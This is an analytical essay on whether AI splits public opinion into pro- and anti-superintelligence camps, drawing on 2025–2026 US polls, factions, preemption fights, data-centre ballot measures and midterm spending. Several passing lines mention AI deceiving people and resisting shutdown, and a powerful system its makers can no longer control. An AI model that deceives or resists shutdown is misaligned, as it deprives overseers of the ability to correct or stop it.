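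Users have had more success protesting when a company withdraws a product they love. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many people complained about losing GPT-4o, which some of them described as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. The episode shows the kind of attachment that these forecasts depend on. But users can mourn a chatbot without thinking it is conscious, just as people mourn a cancelled television series, and most of the protesters wanted the model back for their own benefit.

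Anthropic handled the retirement of its model Claude Opus 3 quite differently. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the company asked the model about its retirement and whether it had any last wishes. The model replied that it was "at peace" and would like an outlet for its writing, so Anthropic set up a blog for it. Because of the gaming problem, these answers reveal very little about whether the model feels anything. But the blog cost almost nothing, so a company can afford such a gesture even if it is unsure whether the model has feelings. Protecting AI systems will be much more controversial when it means giving up revenue.

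None of this amounts to a cleavage as Bartolini and Mair define it. Some users may feel that defending their AI companions is part of who they are, but these users share no obvious occupation, class or region, and their organisations are tiny.

### Why defenders of AI are not Cosmists

Unlike a Cosmist, someone who wants AI systems protected may want people to build fewer of them, or none. A person who fears that AI can suffer has a good reason to oppose creating it by the million, just as a dog lover may campaign against puppy farms. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium for this kind of reason, although Birch thinks one would be almost impossible to achieve. The AIMS surveys found that the public attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and that support for banning sentience-related technologies rose over the same period. The surveys don't establish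 that the same people changed their minds about both, but the two views are compatible.

Whether to build superhuman AI and whether AI has moral standing are therefore separate questions, and people can combine the answers in four ways:

| | AI systems could have moral standing | AI systems are only tools |
|---|---|---|
| Build superhuman AI | Cosmists, and successionists who value AI for its own sake | Accelerationists who want AI to serve people |
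| Do not build it | People who fear creating machines that suffer | Terrans who fear only for humanity |

Cosmists hold an extreme view about moral standing, since they count a single artilect as worth a trillion trillion people. But a defender of AI rights might think that a sentient machine deserves roughly the consideration that people give a dog, and would then find the Cosmists' valuation monstrous.

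### Could the two divisions merge?

Money is one reason to expect the two disputes to stay separate. Caviola points out that companies could earn trillions by owning AI workers, and would lose that income if the workers owned themselves. The people with the most to gain from building advanced AI would then be among the strongest opponents of its rights. A company might still welcome limited legal personhood for AI if it made the AI, rather than the company, liable for accidents. Maynard's bill is meant to prevent this.

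Fear of machine suffering and fear of human extinction also lead to the same policy at first. Caviola argued in 2024 that slowing the development of AI would help with both dangers. Before anyone has built a powerful system, Terrans and defenders of AI can both vote against building one.

This alliance may not survive once the system exists. Terrans would want to confine the system, retrain it and be able to switch it off. Some defenders of AI would see these measures as imprisonment, brainwashing and killing. They might then side with the system's makers, or at least with Cosmists, against their allies of a few years earlier.

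Voting rights would link the two questions even more closely. Caviola's companion post *AI rights will divide us* considers what would happen if each AI had a vote, as each human does. Copying an AI is far easier than raising a child, so AI voters could soon outnumber human ones. A campaign for kindness would then have become a dispute about species dominance, which de Garis thought would lead to war. Some Terrans might oppose even modest protections for fear that they would lead to this outcome.

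Caviola considered the chance of a civil war over AI rights very low, though he found some disturbing similarities to the American Civil War, in which the end of slavery threatened slaveholders' wealth and political power as well as their beliefs. His revised account, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (2026), predicts deep disagreement and warns of political polarisation, unstable regulation and tension between countries. It also recommends relying less exclusively on consciousness when making policy, so that governments need not wait to learn whether AI systems are conscious, since they may never find out.

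Bales and Gabriel (2026) suggest in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* that people who disagree permanently about consciousness could still agree on particular policies, or reach compromises that give each side something. A good candidate is storing retired models instead of deleting them. This can satisfy people who think deletion is killing, and people who think the models are software lose only a little disk space. Compromise is much harder over a powerful system that is still running, that many people believe is conscious, and that its makers can no longer safely control. If the two divisions merge, it will probably be over a decision to switch off such a system.

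## Whether public opinion is evenly divided

To test his forecast, de Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build "godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that the machines would decide to wipe humanity out. In his 2008 paper, he reports that the votes were usually close to even, with the Cosmists getting between about 40% and 60%. He thought an even split would make the war more bitter. It also affects whether the 2008 version of the war could happen at all.

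### Votes at the end of a lecture

These votes are weak evidence of public opinion. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about artificial brains, so they were probably more interested in technology than most people. They had also just listened to a practised speaker who was privately a Cosmist.

De Garis gives no counts, so the closest votes could have come from a full lecture hall or a seminar of a dozen students. Even if the public were split exactly in half, and he had somehow drawn an audience of 50 people from it at random, the result could easily miss 50% by

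1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points, in either direction. The whole range he reports could therefore be chance.

A vote with only two options also hides doubt. De Garis noticed that most people were, like him, "highly ambivalent" about artilects. Someone who feels both awe and horror still has to vote yes or no, so a room of undecided people can split evenly without one committed Cosmist or Terran among them.

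### Surveys about superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the large survey closest to de Garis's question. The polling firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI. Respondents read a description of AI that can improve itself and far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. They also read that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. They rated reasons on both sides before choosing how companies should proceed.

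Bryson Gillette classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" to building superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever build it and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% gave ambiguous answers, and only 16% wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts the "as quickly as possible" group at 5%.

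Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, summarized this in an institute statement as "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who are happy for companies to develop superhuman AI like any other product, and people who were undecided. The 64% figure is a fairer measure of opposition, although it combines people who would never accept superhuman AI with people who might accept it if it were proven safe.

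The survey does support de Garis on one point, because many respondents were ambivalent. Of those surveyed, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. These figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% must have accepted both reasons. But this survey let people choose to wait, and many ambivalent people probably did.

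The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar poll from June 2026, in which 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. The institute is an advocacy group, and some respondents agree with nearly any reasonable-sounding statement, so the true majority may be smaller.

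Its other questions avoid this problem by making people choose between two policies. People preferred required safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the same ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The apparent size of the camp that wants a ban therefore depends on the alternative. If politicians refused to offer any regulation, many moderate voters might turn to a ban.

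Later surveys had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A few days before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### Attitudes to AI in general

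Most surveys about AI don't mention superhuman machines. These surveys usually find more pessimists than optimists, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the wording. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 39% said AI does more harm than good, mainly because 52% chose a middle answer, that it does equal amounts of each. The other 9% said it does more good.

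People are also more positive about AI in their own lives than in society. In the ABC poll, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. This nearly even split is over whether AI helps them, not whether anyone should build artilects.

Opinions of AI products are also a poor guide to opinions about rules. In an earlier Gallup survey, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer safety rules. Many people who find AI useful must be among the 80%. People can also want rules without opposing superhuman AI, because a strict data security law need not limit how intelligent a machine may be.

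An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A person can hold both views without expecting superhuman machines, for example because they worry that a company might deploy a faulty medical program too early.

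Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Smith's *Poll* (2026) reported an NBC News survey from the same month in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. By September, 70% of adults in a larger survey by NBC News (2026) were more worried than excited about AI. Gallup's longer series is a reason for caution about this trend, because the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 but had already been 40% in 2023.

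| Survey | Date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once safe; 16% ambiguous; 16% normally or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in online panels | Whether companies should wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
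| Gallup, on rules | 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Gallup, on harm | 2026 | US adults | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% harm, 52% equal, 9% good |
| NBC News poll in Smith | March 2026 | Registered voters | Whether risks outweigh benefits | 57% risks, 34% benefits |
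| NBC News | September 2026 | More than 7,000 adults | More worried or more excited | 70% more worried |
| AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 Sept 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC News | October 2026 | US adults, Ipsos KnowledgePanel | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

Poll results on fear of extinction, the central Terran concern, are even more sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Three weeks later, only 33% told the ABC pollsters that AI brought a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible, since someone can be concerned about a risk she considers quite low. But far fewer than 73% of the public would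 act like Terrans.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Exit polls at the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 asked voters about AI. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 56% rated AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

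AI had seemed much less important in surveys before the election. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions a Marquette poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because voters who rate issues one at a time can call all of them crucial, whereas voters who rank them must put one first, and rent or petrol will usually beat AI. The NBC exit poll shows how readily voters give high ratings. AI and data centres came last of the five issues they rated, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) points out, and 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor.

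NBC also asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), from the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, lists the six options, which did not include AI. The economy came first with 39%, followed by the state of democracy with 33%. Because voters could not choose AI, this question does not show how important they considered it, though the ratings probably overstate its importance.

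The question also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for many reasons. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people why they were opposed, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. So some of the 56% in the exit poll were probably voting about water and electricity.

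### Party, age, sex and income

Democrats are more negative about AI than Republicans on most general questions. The ABC poll found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

Yet the partisan gap nearly disappears when people are asked about losing control of superhuman machines. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should wait until they can demonstrate control. Agreement this high leaves little room for the parties to differ, but they also gave similar answers on whether standards were better than a ban.

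It is hard to tell whether the party gap has grown, because few surveys repeat the same question. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Donald Trump's wanted more regulation of AI. That 17-point gap is about the same size as the 16- and 22-point gaps in the 2026 polls by ABC and AP-NORC, though the questions differ. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". Gallup does repeat a question, on whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Republicans are still the most trusting group, but their trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group, so the parties moved closer together on this question at least.

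Survey results on age conflict. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people 40 and over. The AP-NORC poll and Gallup also found young adults especially negative. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, the youngest voters were the least worried, with 41% of those under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The Bryson Gillette respondents who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead were also fairly young.

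Young people may resent AI's effect on their job prospects and still be less frightened of superhuman machines. The polls' results may also differ because of their samples. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in online panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, often for small rewards. Careless answers are a known problem in such panels, particularly from people who give their age as under 30. The ABC poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, so its result for young people is probably more reliable.

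Opinion differs more clearly by sex. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. In the Bryson Gillette survey, two-thirds of those who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead were men. Views on everyday uses of AI also differ by income and education. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, a poll of 1,005 registered voters in November 2025, found that people with household incomes of $50,000 or more were more likely to think AI was good for their jobs and daily lives. Graduates were at least ten points more favourable than other voters on every such question.

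This fits Hughes's 2020 explanation. But opponents of superhuman AI in the Bryson Gillette survey were about as educated as everyone else, so his explanation fits workplace AI better than the machines de Garis had in mind.

Using AI does not seem to turn people into Cosmists either. People who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead did use AI more. Of this group, 42% used it daily, while 27% of those who did not want superhuman AI to go ahead had never tried AI. But enthusiasts may use AI because they already like it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse.

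One result is weak evidence against de Garis's guess about how clever Cosmists would be. Bryson Gillette tested how much people knew about what AI can already do, and support for going ahead with superhuman AI was 13% among those with high scores and 23% among those with low scores. The evidence is weak because people earned credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. Those who had read about these dangers would have scored better and might also have been more worried. People who work in AI were much keener than the public, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

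### China, India and other countries

All these surveys are American, but de Garis forecast a division of all humanity. International surveys have found much more favourable attitudes in parts of Asia. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but only about a fifth of Indians were.

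These comparisons are not enough to count the whole populations of China and India as Cosmist. Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and many of the Indians in Pew's survey had heard little about AI. The questions also concern AI in daily life, and a farmer in Bihar who likes a translation app might still refuse to accept a risk of human extinction.

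If the difference extended to superhuman AI, the camps would follow national borders more closely than de Garis expected. Humanity could then be evenly split even if most people within each country agreed with each other, and an American survey would not show the split.

### How many Cosmists there could be

No large survey has asked whether people want artilects built even at the risk of extinction, so the existing data can only give an upper limit on the number of Cosmists. For American adults, a reasonable upper limit is the 16% in the Bryson Gillette survey who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead. Many of them probably expected it to be safe, or wanted cheaper medicine and faster growth, which would make them accelerationists rather than Cosmists.

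Two other results suggest a lower maximum for the share of Cosmists. Only 8% of likely voters rejected the idea that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI, and only 5% of adults wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. A consistent Cosmist would probably belong to both groups. Some people in each group will have misread the question or answered carelessly, and such errors can greatly distort percentages this small. The true share of Cosmists could be about 5% or well under 1%.

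Even 1% of American adults is more than two and a half million people, which would be plenty for the asteroid colony in de Garis's 2001 draft. A share that small is much harder to reconcile with the 2008 version, at least inside the United States, because one of its two armies would have very few willing recruits.

The Terrans are not a majority either. About 30% of Americans would never allow superhuman AI, and 16% would go ahead now. Another 34% would allow it once it was safe, and they could decide which side is larger. If a company announced that it had solved the problem of control and everyone in this middle group believed it, support for building superhuman AI would rise to 50%. The public could then be as evenly divided as de Garis's audiences, but the argument would be over whether to believe the company, and most of the people on its side would think they were taking no risk.

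## Which camps have formed, and what they fight over

Most people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast do nothing more about it. The people who give money, draft laws and knock on doors are a much smaller group, and in the United States they have not sorted themselves into Cosmists and Terrans. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, sorts them into six factions in the guide that she updated three days after the elections of 3 November 2026. The labels are hers:

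- Tech Right: venture capitalists and their allies, who want fast development and light rules.
- AI Safety: people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and want binding rules for the leading companies now.
- AI Ethics: people who worry mainly about bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists: progressives who object to who controls AI more than to the technology.
- MAGA Populists: Trump supporters who distrust the big technology companies.
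- Pragmatists: people who work on the wording of bills and mostly stay out of campaigns.

These groups often use the same words for different things. *AI Factions*, the September edition of Gage's guide, gives "safety" as an example. AI Safety uses it to mean preventing extinction, AI Ethics to mean preventing discrimination, and MAGA Populists to mean protecting children. The Tech Right hears it as an excuse for rules that would help big companies keep out small ones. A politician who promises "AI safety" can therefore please the first three factions without agreeing with any of them.

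Gage may have put some groups in the wrong camp. She treats Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI ally of the Tech Right, and counts the defeats of three Republican Senate candidates it supported as losses for that side. But Miller and Morris describe it as a conservative group that favours regulating AI, in a Financial Times article that appeared in Arabic, *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*. If they are right, those defeats are not evidence of how much influence the Tech Right's money has.

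The factions disagree about five main issues:

| Issue | What the industry's allies want | What its critics want | Where the critics disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | One national law that overrides them | States keep their stronger laws | How much a national law should cover |
| Data centres | Fast construction | Limits, or a moratorium | Building unions want the construction jobs |
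| Jobs | Growth, which they expect AI to bring | Companies forced to bargain, perhaps by a tax on AI use | Unions have no common position |
| Child safety | The same rules in every state | A legal duty of care towards children | Civil-liberties groups reject age checks |
| Extinction risk | No heavy rules based on it | Binding rules for the leading companies | Some want development shut down, others support Anthropic |

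De Garis expected the last issue to absorb the others, but so far it has gained support mostly through them. According to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), AI safety campaigners did well in elections because they turned an abstract fear of extinction into arguments about jobs, children and data centres.

### Who makes the rules

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the states have been writing their own. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and passed 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies would rather follow one national law, and their allies want it to override state laws on the same matter (federal preemption).

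They first tried to block state AI laws without passing a national law to replace them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders opposed it from the left, and Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it from the right. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The opposition was smaller than the vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

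In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Alan Butler replies that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one the following May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

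The dispute also divides Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He was one of 203 state lawmakers, from 42 states, who signed a letter opposing a new attempt to preempt state AI laws.

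That attempt came from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. After the elections, Trahan began rewriting it to make the national rules a floor. If the national law gave companies 30 days to report a serious incident, a floor would let Utah shorten the deadline to 15 days, which ordinary preemption would prevent, but not extend it to 60.

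Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. She would still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump could veto whatever passed. A deadlock would give each side half of what it wants, because companies would face no national rules but would still have to obey state laws.

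At a debate on 1 December, even the industry's representative agreed that AI needs more oversight. He argued for a "harmonized national approach", while Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The conflict is real and a lot of money is at stake, but legislators settle conflicts of this kind by changing a number or a clause.

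### Sanders, Bannon and the Statement on Superintelligence

The alliance against preemption is broad because its members need to agree on very little. Sanders and Bannon can both oppose a law that would keep states from regulating AI, even if they want the states to do different things.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further. It calls for a ban on developing superhuman AI until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. So did Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; the friar Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

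De Garis would call these people Terrans, or at least conditional ones, and they agree on almost nothing else politically. But signing carries little risk, and the two conditions let people sign who want superhuman AI eventually. A politician who campaigns for a ban takes more of a risk. According to Miller and Morris, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had just won another term in the House, said after the November elections that her party should make stopping advanced AI development and banning superintelligence a priority from the first day. Few members of Congress have gone that far.

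Restricting chip sales to China also has support in both parties. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to replace him, both backed adding new limits to the annual defence bill. Supporters of these limits include people who want to slow AI down everywhere and others who want America to build it first.

### Forty of 41 votes against data centres

Most voters who decided anything about AI in 2026 voted on data centres. On 3 November, ballots in ten states included 41 local measures on them, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to the complete results in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

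Other counts differ because they cover different things. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives Ballotpedia's figure for the whole year, 46 of 47 decided measures. Some sources count places, while others count ballot questions. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts 18 places in Ohio, while the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) counts 21 measures there. Wilmington voted on four zoning changes, so if the other 17 places had one question each, both counts are right.

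The measures were often milder than the headlines suggested. Many apply only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period such as 180 days, yet Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claims that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Despite its title, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found at least six outright bans. It also mentions one of the strictest measures, a ten-year Kansas ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

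A result of 40 out of 41 also overstates how hostile the country is, because opponents choose where to fight. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people collect signatures where they expect to win. The margins are better evidence. By Capital B's reckoning, 77% of those who voted on the measures went against data centres, although opponents of the campaigns reportedly outspent them by about 100 to 1. In Piqua, Ohio, voters approved a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project, according to WOWO. (Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* has them losing office for supporting a ban, which would be odd in a town that had just voted for one.)

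It is less clear how much construction this prevents. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to open 38 gigawatts of new capacity by 2027. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, reports much larger figures. It found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Its figures include projects that stalled after protests or lawsuits without a formal ban, and some of those will have moved to another town.

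A mixed group of people voted for these limits. WIRED reported in 2025 that Republican states such as Indiana were leading the opposition. Capital B traces much of it to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from an xAI facility. It also notes that nearly 80% voted for restrictions in Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long complained about pollution from warehouses and lorries. Angela Huffman, who runs a farm group and campaigned for the ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she doesn't oppose AI at all. Terrans could join this movement but would be a minority in it.

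### Two networks with AI money

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily against the industry's critics in 2024. It aimed to raise so much money that politicians would hesitate to regulate AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

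Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to fight it. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept report that says the company gave the money on condition that it not go to elections. Public First Action has disclosed no other donor, according to Gage. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, has disclosed no donors.

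Both networks have a Democratic branch and a Republican branch, and both have donors who make or finance AI. A Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters" of AI. The fight was mostly between people who expect to profit from advanced AI but disagree about the rules. In September, Gage estimated that less than 2% of the pro-regulation side's money came from outside the industry.

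Their spending totals vary a good deal:

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gage, November, from Transformer | $72.3 million | Super PACs' spending for or against federal candidates: $44.4 million for stricter rules, $27.9 million on the industry's side |
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | Over $63 million for Public First, at least $54 million for Leading the Future | All midterm spending. The first figure is Public First's own |
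| The Intercept, in HR NEWS | $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on primaries |
| Gage, September | Over $185 million | Money raised, most of it unspent |

Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker's totals come from federal election filings for a chosen list of committees, so they leave out state races. One example is the $2 million that a committee in Leading the Future's network spent on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. Bloomberg's higher figures probably include such races, and perhaps issue advertisements. These differences in coverage don't explain every discrepancy. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises TechCrunch, puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries alone at $27.4 million, almost as much as Gage gives for the whole industry side.

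Elon Musk spent much more on the election, over $445 million, mostly for Republicans. He has an AI company, but he supported Republicans for many reasons, so counting his money as part of the AI fight would be misleading.

### The Bores primary

The first real contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for advanced AI. David Weigel thought at the time that the attack had helped Bores. Bores says in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) that he is almost flattered.

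Gage puts total spending at $29.5 million: $21.3 million for Bores from four pro-regulation groups and $8.2 million against him. The Intercept also reports $21.3 million, but its figure covers the two main networks' spending on both sides. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, 35% to 39%.

Leading the Future's target lost, even though his side outspent the group by 2.6 to 1. Lasher, the winner, had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and Michael Bloomberg put about $10 million into a committee that backed him, with no stated interest in AI. The industry didn't gain an ally in Lasher, whom Fortune (2026) quotes as telling the AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The primary is fairly good evidence that money from AI companies can't buy a seat. It is poor evidence of what voters think about AI, because Lasher also wanted to regulate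 it.

Leading the Future's own coalition suffered the longer-term damage. OpenAI employees objected to the attack on Bores, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, distanced himself from it in October.

### How much AI decided in November

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won both chambers of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry, and many of the winners had run against the industry.

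Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but most of them ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, and names three in which it spent money.

Two smaller groups, which attacked candidates they considered friendly to the industry, have the most impressive record. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, though this counts the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice because he is on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans in a terrible year for the party, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing against Republicans.

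Public First's results help separate the effect of party from the effect of AI, because it backed candidates from both parties with money from the same donors. Most of its Democrats won, while most of its Republicans lost. If support for regulating AI had been enough to win close races, those Republicans should have done better. The comparison is crude because the candidates ran in different districts, but it suggests that party mattered much more than AI.

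Voters also had many other reasons to vote against the president's party, which usually loses seats in midterm elections. The Straits Times' *US midterms* mentions the rising cost of living and the war in Iran. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation, cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI as the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

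South Carolina is the best evidence for a larger effect. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, and Leading the Future and a linked committee then spent $4.8 million to save its Republican senator, Darline Graham. She still lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa also drew on voters' unease about data centres when she unseated the Republican governor of Texas. But Democrats gained ground across the country, so all three might have won without the issue.

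Some Democrats did well without attacking AI. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites a finding by Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist, that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support data-centre bans did better than those who did. He has an interest in that conclusion, and candidates in safer states may have felt less need to promise a ban. Still, his finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that a national revolt against AI carried Democrats to power.

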